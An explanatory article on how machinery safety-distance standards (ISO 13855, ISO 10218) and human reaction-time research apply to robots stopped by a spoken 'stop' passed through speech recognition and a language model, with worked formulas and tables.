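# Machinery safety distances applied to voice-commanded robot stops

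## What is a safety distance, and what is a spoken stop?

A safety distance is the space between the point where a protective device reacts to a person and the place where a machine could injure that person. It is needed because a machine such as a press, saw or robot arm keeps moving for a short time after the device reacts, and so does a person walking towards it. If the device is too close to the machine, the person reaches the machine before it has stopped. Engineers therefore calculate the distance from people's approach speed and the time the machine takes to become safe.

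Safety distance calculations were developed for devices such as light beams and pressure-sensitive mats. Robots that take spoken orders are a new case. In many of these robots, a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, turns spoken requests, including "stop", into movements. A person who shouts "stop" at a moving robot also needs to be a certain distance from it, but the person first has to notice the danger and speak, and software then has to recognise the word before the brakes can act.

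### A light curtain in front of a machine

A light curtain consists of two posts, one of which sends a row of parallel light beams to the other. Anyone who walks or reaches between the posts interrupts a beam, which stops the machine. The international rules for placing such devices are in *Safety of machinery* (2024), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) that engineers call ISO 13855.

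The central quantity in the standard is the separation distance, S, which is the minimum distance between the point where a safeguard is triggered and the hazard zone that ensures the hazard ends before a person reaches it. The hazard zone is the space in which the moving machine can injure someone. In the simplest case, S depends on the approach speed, K, and the overall system response time, T. K is the speed at which the standard assumes a person moves towards the hazard. T is the time from when the safeguard is triggered until the risk is reduced as intended, which usually means the machine has stopped, although ISO allows for machines that become safe while some parts are still moving.

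T covers more than braking. *Light Curtains light grids* (2020), a leaflet from the International Social Security Association (ISSA), shows a light curtain protecting a punching machine. In this example, T includes the reactions of the curtain and the machine's control, as well as the overtravel, which is the movement that remains before the machine comes to rest.

DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), guidance from the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, contains a worked example with typical values. The machine there is a robot that a sensor watches from above, but the same values serve for a light curtain: a walking speed of 1.6 m/s and a response time of 0.3 s. The clock starts at the instant when a walking person breaks a beam. Over the next 0.3 s the curtain registers the interruption, the control passes on the stop and the machine comes to rest. In that time the person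 covers

K × T = 1.6 m/s × 0.3 s = 0.48 m.

The curtain must therefore stand at least 0.48 m from the hazard zone, plus any allowances the full formula adds for things like an outstretched arm. If it were only 0.30 m away, a walking person would reach the hazard zone about 0.19 s after crossing the curtain, and the machine would keep moving for another 0.11 s. The required distance is proportional to the stopping time, so a machine that needs 0.6 s to stop requires 0.96 m, and each further second of delay adds 1.6 m.

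The value of K is an ordinary walking speed. The ISO standard does not cover running, jumping or falling, and it applies only to people aged 14 and over. For a worker who stands at a machine and reaches into it, the *Machine Guarding eTool*, an online guide from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), uses a hand-speed constant and measures from the light curtain's plane of light to the closest danger point within the operator's reach.

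### From the microphone to the brakes

A spoken stop replaces the light beam with a microphone and a chain of programs. In a robot that runs on a language model, the word typically passes through seven stages:

1. The microphone converts the sound of the voice into a stream of digital audio.
2. Endpointing decides that the speaker has finished, usually by waiting for a set length of silence.
3. Speech recognition converts the audio into text.
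4. The language model takes the text as input and selects an action for the robot.
5. The stop command carries that selection to the robot as a software message.
6. The controller, the computer that drives the robot's motors, receives the message and initiates the stop.
7. The brakes, or the motors working against the motion, bring the robot to a standstill.

*How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus, 2026) describes such a chain on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. A speakerphone picks up the operator's voice, and the speech recogniser Whisper transcribes it. A cloud-hosted language model then responds with tool calls, which are requests to run one of the robot's predefined functions. "Stop" is one of these functions, alongside walking and turning.

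*Reducing Latency in LLM-Based Natural Language Commands Processing for Robot Navigation* (2025) describes a simpler chain. Google's speech recogniser transcribes the command, ChatGPT converts the transcript into a fixed format, and a script checks the first word of the result. "Move" drives the robot forwards or backwards, and "rotate" turns it. If the model's output does not follow the format, the script cannot send the robot any command. A spoken stop that failed this way would leave the robot moving, which is more serious than a failed request to fetch something.

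Endpointing, or detecting when a speaker has finished, is probably the least familiar of these stages, because people do it in conversation without thinking. A program receiving a stream of audio gets no direct sign that the speaker is done. In the method of *Improving endpoint detection in end-to-end streaming ASR for conversational speech* (2025), a small neural network labels each short slice of audio as speech or silence, and the system declares an endpoint after an unbroken silence of a chosen length. If that length is too short, the system interrupts people who speak slowly, but increasing it delays every response. *Voice Agents* (2026) describes this compromise as unavoidable for any system that relies on pauses.

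The wait also delays every later step. *Endpoint Anticipation for Low-Latency Spoken Dialogue* (Udupa, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) explains that the endpoint triggers the remaining steps one after another, so the language model cannot begin its response while the person is still speaking. The paper proposes a program that predicts the end of an utterance and starts the language model early. The program is of little use for a one-word command, because its training excluded utterances shorter than two seconds.

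A robot does not really need to detect an endpoint before it acts on a stop command. *Voice Agents* distinguishes the estimate that a speaker has finished from the decision to act on what the system has understood so far. It makes sense for a robot to hear all of "bring me the cup" before it moves. But it can halt as soon as it hears "stop" and process the rest of the sentence afterwards, because an unnecessary halt usually does little harm.

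Some designers have shortened the chain accordingly. *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (Sangchai, Boonpun and colleagues, 2025) describes a voice interface for a UR3e, a small industrial arm. An ordinary instruction reaches the language model that plans the movements only after the speaker ends it with "execute". The system must still transcribe "STOP" before it can act on it, but the command then skips the planning and halts the arm at once. The arm stays still until someone says "OKAY".

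*VoiceGuard* (Xiao and Cossovich, 2026) also removes that step. It describes a wheelchair-mounted robot arm for people with limited use of their own arms. Requests go over the network to a language model that processes the audio directly. A separate keyword spotter, a small program that detects only a few fixed words, handles the stop without a transcript or language model. It runs continuously on a laptop and sends the stop straight to the arm's controller, so the stop still works if the network connection or the language model fails.

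### Five intervals

In all of these designs, the time between the start of the danger and the robot's standstill divides into the same five intervals.

| Symbol | Name | Starts when | Ends when |
|---|---|---|---|
| t_h | Noticing time | the dangerous movement starts | the person begins to say "stop" |
| t_w | Word time | the person begins to say "stop" | the word ends |
| t_s | Software time | the word ends | a stop signal reaches the robot's controller |
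| t_r | Controller time | the stop signal arrives | braking begins |
| t_b | Braking time | braking begins | the robot stands still |

Their sum is the full stopping time:

full stopping time = t_h + t_w + t_s + t_r + t_b.

t_s includes speech recognition, the language model, the delivery of the command and any wait for silence. A keyword spotter therefore shortens t_s but not the other four intervals. The last interval depends on the robot and the kind of stop. According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, a robot can lose power immediately, with each joint braking as fast as it can, or keep power while it slows down along its planned path.

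The division also helps readers interpret published figures, because researchers start and stop timing at different points. Xiao and Cossovich measure from the end of the spoken word to the last movement of the arm's joints, which gives t_s + t_r + t_b. Udupa and colleagues study conversation, where the relevant delay ends with the first sound of the computer's reply. Their figures include the time to synthesise speech, which a stop does not need, and omit braking time.

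The sum t_s + t_r + t_b is the nearest equivalent of T for a light curtain, since it runs from when the sensor has received its signal to standstill. This sum covers the whole delay for a curtain, but a spoken stop first adds t_h and t_w, and the robot is already moving dangerously during both. Leaving them out would make the distance too short by 1.6 m for every second that a walking person spends noticing the danger and saying the word.

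### Who or what triggers the stop

A light curtain triggers a stop when a person walks into it, even if they don't know that the machine is dangerous or that the curtain is there. Someone who is tired or looking the other way gets the same protection as someone who is alert. According to OSHA's technical manual, fenced-off industrial robots are usually set up so that the installation automatically reaches a safe state when a worker enters the safeguarded space.

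A spoken stop works only if a person is watching, recognises that the movement is wrong and not simply the next step of the task, and decides to speak. This makes its safety distance hard to calculate. ISO defines the response time of a protective device as a maximum, which a manufacturer can test for and state. Nobody can state a maximum for t_h, because a person may fail to notice the danger and never say the word, in which case no distance is large enough.

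In the standard picture, a person walks towards a stationary machine, but Xiao and Cossovich's arm moves towards its user's body, and the user often cannot push it away or move aside. The gap then closes at the arm's speed, so the user has only as much time as the arm takes to cross it.

Speech does have an advantage over a light beam, because a person can recognise dangers that no simple sensor registers. Bajrami and colleagues give the example of a robot that hands over a tool blade-first. A fixed program can easily enforce a rule such as "halt when a human is within half a metre", they argue, but a rule about how to hand over a knife is much harder to express as a sensor threshold. Xiao and Cossovich point out that the built-in protections of robot arms respond to a collision or to an exceeded speed or force limit, and contain no information about what the user wants. A spoken stop supplies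 that information, and it can also come from a bystander who sees the danger before the person at risk does.

Robot standards distinguish stops by what triggers them. A safeguard triggers a protective stop automatically. In the definition that the OPC Foundation, an industrial data-standards body, takes from the robot standard ISO 10218, the robot also keeps its program so that it can restart easily. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the emergency-stop standard ISO 13850, defines an emergency stop as one that a person triggers with a single action to avert a hazard or reduce an existing one. *Safety-rated Stop Function*, a Doosan Robotics manual page, makes the same distinction for a commercial product. Pressing the red switch causes an emergency stop, and a signal from connected protective equipment causes a protective stop.

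A spoken stop belongs in the same category as an emergency stop because a person triggers it, although ISO 13850 describes a hand-operated emergency stop device.

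## How do the standards calculate the distance?

K × T is the distance a person walks while the machine is stopping. It would be the whole separation distance if a safeguard reacted to the very tip of a finger and measured its position without error. Real safeguards do neither, so the 2024 edition of ISO 13855 adds two further distances. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a summary from a German maker of safety equipment, gives the formula as

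S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z.

D_DS, the reaching distance, is how far a hand or arm can get past the safeguard before the safeguard reacts. Z combines several allowances, mostly for measurement error. S must be at least 100 mm, however quickly the machine stops.

ISO tells planners to use the distance given in the standard for their type of machine, if there is one. Otherwise, they use the formula to calculate S for every hazard zone and keep the largest result. If the room is too small for that distance, they have to change the machine or choose another safeguard.

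### Approach speed and response time

K is 2,000 mm/s for hands and arms and 1,600 mm/s for walking. According to Pilz, a planner who gets more than 500 mm with the faster value may repeat the calculation with the slower one, but must then keep a distance of at least 500 mm. Leuze's *Parallel approach*, a calculation guide from a sensor manufacturer, also uses walking speed for distances above 500 mm. This is presumably because a hand can reach quickly across a short gap, but the body has to follow at walking pace over a longer one.

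Leaving D_DS and Z aside, a machine with a response time of 0.2 s needs 2,000 × 0.2 = 400 mm, and the planner has to use the faster speed. With 0.3 s, the first result is 600 mm. The planner may then recalculate with walking speed, 1,600 × 0.3 = 480 mm, but has to increase the result to 500 mm. The planner may use walking speed for any machine that takes more than a quarter of a second to stop. ISO calls both speeds time-tested and proven in practice, though neither is a physical limit.

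The response time T has three parts:

T = t_c + t_b + tolerance.

Here t_c is the time the safety devices need to register the event and pass on the stop command (the control response time), and t_b is the braking time. Pilz writes these as t_SRP/CS and t_ME. The tolerance covers factors such as measurement uncertainty and changes in friction. For a spoken stop, the sum of the software time t_s and the controller time t_r replaces t_c.

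On a new machine, engineers can calculate T from these parts or measure it. If they measure it, they stop the machine ten times and use the highest value. If nine stops take 0.27 s and one takes 0.30 s, T is 0.30 s, which makes the distance 48 mm longer than it would be with 0.27 s.

Ten measurements are enough for a brake whose stopping time varies by a few milliseconds. If nothing about the machine changes, the next stop has a 1 in 11 chance of being slower than all ten, but each extra millisecond adds only 1.6 mm to the safety distance. The rule works less well for a delay that is usually short and occasionally very long, as can happen with software that depends on a network. If one response in fifty hangs for several seconds, ten measurements will miss it about four times out of five, and the measured T will then be much shorter than the actual T sometimes is.

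### Reach and measurement error

A light curtain with widely spaced beams lets a hand through before any beam breaks. The relevant property is the detection capability, d_e, which is the size of the smallest object that reliably triggers the device.

DGUV explains how d_e determines the reach through an upright detection zone. At 55 mm, a sensor typically detects an upper arm from the elbow upwards, so a forearm and outstretched hand may already be inside. For sensors between 40 and 55 mm the standard has the formula

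D_DT = 12 × (d_e − 40) + 208 mm,

where D_DT is the distance for reaching through. At 55 mm this gives 12 × 15 + 208 = 388 mm. Above 55 mm the sensor can miss a whole arm, and planners have to assume 850 mm.

The formula agrees with an older one for finer light curtains, 8 × (d − 14), at d = 40 mm, where both give 208 mm. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) still uses the older formula, with the earlier symbol C for the reaching distance.

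People can reach through, over or under a detection zone, and D_DS is the largest of the three reach distances. Reaching over can require the largest distance. DGUV gives 1,200 mm for someone who leans over a horizontal zone with an outstretched arm.

Z depends on the application. DGUV lists these possible parts:

- Z_P, the error in the person's measured position
- Z_M, the error in the machine's measured position
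- Z_R, an allowance for false readings caused by a reflector near the sensor
- Z_F, an allowance for moving machinery with too little ground clearance
- Z_B, an allowance for brakes on moving machinery that weaken over time
- the detection capability itself, because a body part may have to be completely inside the zone before the sensor registers it

DGUV applies all of this to the robot in its worked example. Cameras above the robot monitor a cylinder of space around it. ISO 13855 mentions such three-dimensional systems but has no detailed rules for positioning them, so DGUV adapts the rules for flat detection zones. K × T is 480 mm, as before, and Z_P is 50 mm. The top of the cylinder is high enough that reaching over it adds nothing to the distance.

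| Detection capability d_e | K × T | Reach D_DT | Z_P | d_e, added again as part of Z | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 mm | 480 mm | 388 mm | 50 mm | 55 mm | 973 mm |
| 70 mm | 480 mm | 850 mm | 50 mm | 70 mm | 1,450 mm |
| 200 mm | 480 mm | 850 mm | 50 mm | 200 mm | 1,580 mm |

The walking distance is about half of S in the first row and less than a third in the last. Replacing the 70 mm sensor with the 55 mm one reduces S by 477 mm, almost as much as making the robot stop instantly would. Going from 200 mm to 70 mm reduces S by only 130 mm, because both sensors can miss an arm.

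These proportions hold only for fast stops. The walking distance, K × T, grows with T, while reach and measurement error stay the same. With the coarsest sensor, the walking distance exceeds the other terms combined once T passes about 0.7 s. At T = 3 s it would be 4.8 m, and the choice of sensor would have little effect on the total distance.

### A hazard that moves

The calculation for the DGUV robot does not include the robot's speed because the hazard zone is a cylinder that already contains every point the arm can reach. The person has to be kept out of the whole cylinder, however the arm moves inside it.

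That approach is wasteful for a large robot and doesn't work for one that drives or walks, since its hazard zone would be the whole building. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* describes a humanoid beside a light curtain. The robot may walk towards the curtain while a person approaches from the other side, so the gap closes at the sum of their speeds. The designers limit this closing speed by restricting the robot's route and commanded speed. They treat their value of S as a worst-case estimate rather than a certified distance, partly because the stopping time depends on how the robot keeps its balance and where it is in its stride.

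The 2024 edition of ISO 13855 has a calculation for moving hazards. When nobody knows from which direction a person will come, Pilz gives the distance as

S = (K × T) + D_DS + S_M + Z.

The new term, S_M, is the distance the machine itself travels between the trigger and standstill. To derive it with school physics, let v_0 be the robot's speed at the moment of the trigger, a its possible acceleration and b its deceleration when braking. Pilz uses d for deceleration, but this section uses b because d is also the symbol for detection capability. Without the tolerance, T = t_c + t_b.

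During the control response time the robot has not yet received the order to brake. In the worst case it is speeding up, and it travels

v_0 × t_c + (a/2) × t_c².

At the end of this phase its speed has risen to v_0 + a × t_c. It then brakes from that higher speed and travels a further

(v_0 + a × t_c) × t_b − (b/2) × t_b².

Adding the two distances gives

S_M = v_0 × T + (a/2) × t_c² + a × t_c × t_b − (b/2) × t_b².

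The version on Pilz's page has the first, second and fourth terms but lacks the third, a × t_c × t_b. This cross term is the extra distance the robot covers while braking because it gained speed before the brakes acted.

The formula needs the cross term. If a robot is standing still at the trigger, accelerates at a for the whole of t_c and then brakes at the same rate, it moves forward by a × t_c². The full formula gives this distance, but without the cross term the two remaining terms cancel and S_M is zero. Pilz's page is a summary, so the standard may still include the term that the page omits. Anyone calculating a real distance should use the formula in clause 6.2 of the standard and check that the term is there.

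The omission makes little difference when the safety circuit responds quickly, but it becomes serious when the response time is long. The following figures illustrate this for a robot that starts at 1 m/s, can accelerate at 1 m/s² and brakes at 2 m/s² to a standstill.

| Control response t_c | Speed when braking begins | Braking time t_b | S_M without the cross term | Cross term | Full S_M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
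| 0.1 s | 1.1 m/s | 0.55 s | 0.35 m | 0.06 m | 0.41 m |
| 0.5 s | 1.5 m/s | 0.75 s | 0.81 m | 0.38 m | 1.19 m |
| 1.0 s | 2.0 m/s | 1.00 s | 1.50 m | 1.00 m | 2.50 m |
| 2.0 s | 3.0 m/s | 1.50 s | 3.25 m | 3.00 m | 6.25 m |

A long response time increases the cross term in two ways, because the robot gains more speed before it brakes and then takes longer to lose that speed. With a 2 s response time, omitting the term would underestimate the robot's travel by about half.

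Few robots would keep accelerating for two seconds, and a speed limit greatly reduces the distance. If the same robot cannot exceed 1.5 m/s, it travels about 3.4 m in the last case instead of 6.25 m. A reliable speed limit is therefore especially valuable on a robot that is slow to react.

The standard has a separate formula for people whose direction of approach is known. This formula was wrong in the German edition, so DIN (2025), the German standards body, issued a warning notice asking users to check immediately whether the error could cause harm. The corrected version appears to combine the distances travelled by the machine and the person using the law of cosines, which gives the third side of a triangle. When the two move straight towards each other, the result is the sum of their distances.

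### Speed and separation monitoring

Industrial robots have their own distance formula, which is used for speed and separation monitoring. In this safety function, sensors track people, and the robot automatically slows or stops to keep the required distance. ISO 13855 calls a function of this kind speed and separation control. People may work near the moving robot without a fence or light curtain, as long as they are far enough away.

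The formula first appeared in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) traces how it entered the main robot standard, ISO 10218. The specification covered robots that share a workspace with people, which the 2011 edition of ISO 10218 had not dealt with, and the 2025 edition took over much of its content. Speed and separation monitoring is now in clause 5.14.5 of ISO 10218-2:2025, the part on complete robot installations, and the formulas are in Annex L. This annex is normative, so anyone who claims to meet the standard has to follow it. Because ISO 10218 is a standard for one type of machine, it takes precedence over ISO 13855 where the two conflict.

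The protective separation distance, S_p, is the shortest distance allowed between a person and any dangerous moving part of the robot:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

*A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) defines each part. In the table, v_h is the person's speed towards the robot and v_r is the robot's speed towards the person. The reaction time, T_r in the robotics papers, is t_c here, and the stopping time, T_s in those papers, is t_b.

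| Part | Meaning | Value at steady speed and with even braking |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | distance the person moves while the robot reacts and brakes | v_h × (t_c + t_b) |
| S_r | distance the robot moves before it begins to brake | v_r × t_c |
| S_s | distance the robot moves while braking | v_r × t_b − (b/2) × t_b² |
| C | distance a body part can enter the sensor's field before detection | depends on the sensor |
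| Z_d | uncertainty about the person's position | depends on the sensor |
| Z_r | uncertainty about the robot's position | depends on the robot |

A person and a robot can come much closer while the robot brakes, as *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) points out, so the current gap between them is not enough to judge safety by. A one-metre gap is too small if the two would move 1.2 m closer before the robot stops. S_p therefore has to include everything that happens after the order to stop.

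If the sensors do not measure the person's speed, v_h is 1.6 m/s, the same walking speed as in ISO 13855. This follows from the account in *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021), which also works through an example for a very quick robot arm. The arm moves at up to 5 m/s, reacts in 4 ms and stops in a further 100 ms over a distance of 50 mm. S_p comes to 0.236 m before any allowance for the sensor:

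1.6 × 0.104 + 5 × 0.004 + 0.05 = 0.236 m.

The 50 mm braking distance looks too short, because an arm that slows evenly from 5 m/s to zero in 100 ms covers 250 mm. The 50 mm figure probably comes from a slower movement. With 250 mm, the result would be about 0.44 m.

*Safe physical HRI* (2019), a study of human-robot interaction, calculates an S_p of 1.17 m for another robot. This includes 0.85 m for the person's movement, 0.10 m for the robot's movement during its reaction time and 0.22 m for its braking distance. The calculation uses half the robot's top speed to account for slowing down. This is correct for the braking distance, but the robot has not started to slow down during its reaction time. At full speed, the reaction-time distance would double to 0.20 m, and S_p would be about 1.27 m.

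The choice of v_h can matter more than either of these details. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes that a person moves at only 0.8 m/s because the workspace is small. The arm moves at 0.3 m/s, reacts in 0.08 s and stops in 0.15 s, and the allowances for the sensor and robot total 0.12 m. If the arm brakes at a constant rate, S_p is about 0.35 m, compared with about 0.53 m at the standard walking speed.

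A robot can also recalculate the distance as it moves. The factory robot in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) does so every 0.1 s. Its stop zone is a set of spheres around the parts of the arm, and the spheres grow when the arm speeds up and shrink when it slows down. Safety interventions made production take 11% longer, but it was still faster than with a conventional method that slows the robot according to distance.

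### The same sum in both standards

In the talk *3D-BWS und dynamische Sicherheitsabstände*, given while ISO 13855 was being revised, Pilz engineer Hoberg (2023) described the standard's coming rules for moving hazards as a two-dimensional simplification of the ISO/TS 15066 calculation. He warned that the two documents use different symbols. Once the symbols are matched, the formulas contain the same distances.

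| Distance | ISO 13855:2024 | ISO 10218-2:2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Travel of the person | K × T | S_h |
| Travel of the robot | S_M | S_r + S_s |
| Reach before detection | D_DS | C |
| Uncertainty about positions | Z | Z_d + Z_r |

The first row matches because T is the reaction time plus the braking time, and K is the person's speed. For the second row, suppose that the robot keeps a steady speed until it brakes. Then a is zero, both terms with a in S_M disappear, and what remains is

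v_0 × t_c + v_0 × t_b − (b/2) × t_b²,

which is S_r + S_s. The last two rows can both count as uncertainty in a broad sense, since they allow for what the sensor has not yet detected or has measured wrongly. Either way, the required distance is human travel plus robot travel plus uncertainty.

Many robotics papers assume a steady speed during the reaction time, and under that assumption Pilz's version and the full derivation agree. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* defines S_r and S_s more generally, as the robot's speed added up over each phase. If the robot accelerates during the first phase, it enters the second at the higher speed, and the sum contains the missing cross term, a × t_c × t_b. This supports including the term in ISO 13855 as well.

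The two standards differ more in use than in content. A fixed curtain must always be far enough away for the worst case. With speed and separation monitoring, the distance can change with the current positions and speeds, so Hoberg expects much smaller distances. This requires the system to locate both the person and the robot in the same coordinate system.

A voice-commanded stop has to react quickly. If a robot approaches a walking person at a steady 1 m/s, each second of reaction time adds 2.6 m to the safety distance, instead of the 1.6 m it would add if the robot were stationary. It adds more if the robot is accelerating.

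The same formula can give the highest permitted speed for a given distance. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) solves it for the robot's speed and obtains

v_max = √(v_h² + (b × t_c)² + 2b × (S − C)) − b × t_c − v_h,

where S is now the actual distance between person and robot. Suppose that the person is 1.5 m away and walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the robot brakes at 2 m/s², and C is 0.1 m. A robot that reacts in 0.1 s may then approach at up to 1.06 m/s. With a reaction time of 0.5 s, the limit falls to 0.43 m/s. At 0.875 s it is zero, because the person alone covers the available 1.4 m before the robot even begins to brake.

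## How long does a person take to notice the danger and say "stop"?

In the last example, a reaction time of 0.875 s left the robot no permitted speed. A person can take that long just to notice a wrong movement and say "stop", before any software starts to work. Researchers have rarely measured the noticing time t_h and the word time t_w for a spoken stop, but they have measured how quickly people press an emergency button. In both cases, the person first has to see the movement and decide to stop it.

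### Reacting with the hand

Most of this research dates from the 1980s and concerns technicians who program a robot with a teach pendant, a hand-held control panel, while standing within reach of the arm. According to *Safe manual control of slow-moving industrial robots* (1987), the injured person was adjusting, repairing or programming the machine in 27 of 36 robot injuries in Sweden. These technicians had to work inside the safety fence, so they depended on stopping the arm themselves. In *Systems Considerations on Robot End Effector Speed as a Risk Factor*, Etherton (1987) treated stopping time as the sum of the times for perception, decision, hand movement, controller response and braking. The stopping time for a spoken command has the same structure, except that speech replaces the hand movement and there is software between the person and the controller.

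Helander, Karwan and Etherton (1987), in *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*, developed the human part of this sum:

reaction time = T_p + T_d + T_m.

T_p is the time a person needs to perceive the movement and recognise it as possibly dangerous. T_d is the time needed to decide whether to stop the robot, and T_m is the time needed to move the hand to the button. Perception usually takes 0.05 to 0.2 s. In the model, it takes longest, perhaps 0.3 s, when the movement is barely visible, and less time as the movement becomes easier to see. A large, fast, well-lit arm is easier to see than a small grey one in front of a grey wall, and a demanding task makes any arm harder to notice.

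For the hand movement, the model uses Fitts' law, a rule from psychology for how long people take to reach a target:

T_m = I_m × log₂(D/S + 0.5).

D is the distance from the hand to the button, S is the size of the button, and I_m is a constant of about 0.07 to 0.12 s. If the hand is 20 cm from a button 2.5 cm wide, T_m is between 0.22 and 0.37 s. Helander and colleagues offered these equations as a framework for later experiments and had not yet fitted most of the coefficients.

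Nine men aged 20 to 60 took part in a pilot experiment. In each trial, a robot arm moved back and forth between a start and a target position 20 to 30 times. On three randomly chosen passes, the arm went beyond the target, and the men had to hit an emergency button.

| Speed of the arm | Mean reaction time | Mean overrun |
|---|---|---|
| 15 cm/s | about 0.40 s | 6 cm |
| 25 cm/s | about 0.31 s | about 7.5 cm |
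| 45 cm/s | about 0.25 s | 10.9 cm |

The men reacted sooner to the faster arm because its wrong movement was easier to see. The faster arm still travelled further before they stopped it, but tripling the speed less than doubled the overrun. Each of the three overruns was close to 3.5 cm plus the distance the arm covers in 0.16 s. Perhaps the men needed to see roughly 3.5 cm of wrong movement at any speed and then pressed the button very quickly. If so, slowing a robot down helps less than one would expect, since an arm moving at 5 cm/s would take 0.7 s just to cover those 3.5 cm.

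Reaching for the button accounts for only part of these times. Collins (1989), in *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*, had twelve young men rest three fingers on a touch pad, watch a robot and hit the stop button when the robot malfunctioned. Their mean reach times ranged from 0.110 s for a large button on the front of the pendant to 0.169 s for a small one on its left side. The timer started only when the fingers left the pad, so these figures exclude the time spent noticing the malfunction and deciding to stop the robot.

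People respond more slowly when their hand is further from the button. In pilot tests in Fukaya's *Evaluation of Danger Perception Ability by Tactile Sense of the Aged* (1993), people felt with one hand whether a small robot had started to move. They took 0.39 s to respond when the other hand was already on the button and 0.72 s when it was not. When they were also reading a book, they took 0.61 s and 0.92 s. Having the hand off the button added about 0.3 s in both cases.

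### The choice of a slow speed

A technician needs time to react, so standards bodies in the 1980s limited how fast a robot could move while someone was teaching it. The American robot standard of 1986 set the limit at 25 cm/s (ten inches per second), and ISO proposed the same figure. Underwriters Laboratories, a US testing organisation, preferred 15 cm/s, and Japanese guidance recommended 14 cm/s. Helander and Karwan (1987), in *Human Motor Reactions to Dangerous Motions in Robot Operations*, called the 25 cm/s limit "clearly arbitrary" and reported that members of the committees responsible for it agreed.

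The Japanese figure came from an experiment that Sugimoto and colleagues published in 1984. Eleven people pressed a button on a teach pendant to make a robot arm rise, but the arm came towards them instead, as if they had pressed the wrong button. They took 0.53 s on average to stop it. To set the speed limit, Sugimoto's group added two standard deviations to this average, which gave 1.42 s. At 14 cm/s, the arm would travel just under 20 cm in that time and stop just short of a technician's face, which would be 20 to 30 cm away.

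Beauchamp (1989), in *A study of human performance*, later arrived at 17 cm/s from tests with five students and four industrial workers. He assumed the same distance of 20 to 30 cm and recommended the lower speed for robots without a dead-man switch, which the technician has to keep holding for the robot to move. The reaction times from Sugimoto's experiment give the following travel at each proposed speed, without braking.

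| Slow speed | Recommended by | Travel in 0.53 s | Travel in 1.42 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm/s | American standard, ISO | 13 cm | 36 cm |
| 17 cm/s | Beauchamp | 9 cm | 24 cm |
| 15 cm/s | Underwriters Laboratories | 8 cm | 21 cm |
| 14 cm/s | Japanese guidance | 7 cm | 20 cm |

All four speeds look safe for someone with an average reaction time, but 25 cm/s is too fast for someone who reacts slowly, even at a distance of 30 cm.

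Even 1.42 s is not a maximum. The standard deviation in Sugimoto's experiment was about 0.45 s, almost as large as the mean. Reaction times cannot be negative, so a spread this wide implies that most people were quick and a few were very slow, and two standard deviations above the mean do not reliably cover the slow ones. It is also unclear what the subjects did. Helander and Karwan's full report describes them as releasing a button they were holding, whereas the shorter conference paper has them pushing a stop button. If they only had to let go, the figures include no time for reaching.

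People are also poor judges of how much room they need. Helander and Karwan describe an experiment in which Nagamachi asked subjects to stand as close to an approaching robot arm as they thought safe. At 46 cm/s they chose a median distance of 19.5 cm, which the arm would cross in 0.42 s. At 14 cm/s they chose 1.3 cm, which it would cross in less than 0.1 s. The slow arm clearly did not look dangerous to them, though they were students in a laboratory and may have trusted the experimenter to keep them safe.

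### From the hand to the voice

Shouting "stop" requires no hand movement, but it adds the time to start speaking, which is part of t_h, and the time to say the word, t_w.

Mantegna, Poeppel and Orpella (2026), in *Mu rhythm motor–auditory delay in imagined speech mirrors overt speech timing*, measured how quickly people start speaking after a visual cue, as preparation for a brain-imaging study. Forty people saw "pa", "ta" or "ka" on a screen and said it aloud. The median time from the appearance of the syllable to the first sound was 0.412 s. These people were ready to speak and knew roughly what they would have to say. To get consistent timing, the researchers gave irregular speakers more practice and excluded thirteen who did not meet their criteria. A person with only one word to say might start a little sooner, but a robot's movement is seldom as clear a signal as a syllable on a screen.

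Measured durations of a shouted "stop" are hard to find. The nearest figures come from *Studying brain activity during word-by-word interactions using wireless EEG* (Goregliad Fjaellingsdal, Schwenke and colleagues, 2020), in which 26 German speakers read sentences aloud in pairs, taking turns after every word. On average, speakers began a word 0.49 s after it appeared and took 0.54 s to say it. The words ranged from "um" to "ausgehen", and the speakers had no need to hurry. "Stop" should be shorter than average because it has only one syllable, though people may draw it out when they shout. About 0.5 s is a reasonable working value for t_w until someone measures a shouted "stop".

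Together, the median speech onset and the average word take about 0.95 s. In Fukaya's main experiment, people holding the stop button while watching a larger robot pressed it after about 0.25 s. Speaking is therefore about 0.7 s slower than pressing a button already in the hand, and about 0.4 s slower if the hand first has to find the button. Speaking becomes faster once the person would have to walk to the button, because a single 0.6 m step at 1.6 m/s already takes 0.4 s. This comparison leaves out the time for speech recognition, which a button doesn't need, so the voice's actual advantage begins at a greater distance.

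The extra half second for the word would also have changed the Japanese calculation. In 1.92 s instead of 1.42 s, an arm moving at 14 cm/s travels 27 cm, which is too far if the face is 20 cm away. To stay under 20 cm, the arm would have to slow to about 10 cm/s, and that still allows no time for the software or the brakes to act.

### Mistakes that take seconds to recognise

In all of the button experiments, the subjects knew what a wrong movement would look like. Robots that take spoken orders make less obvious mistakes. An arm reaching smoothly for the wrong object moves just like one reaching for the right object, so a person has to compare the movement with the request to notice the mistake.

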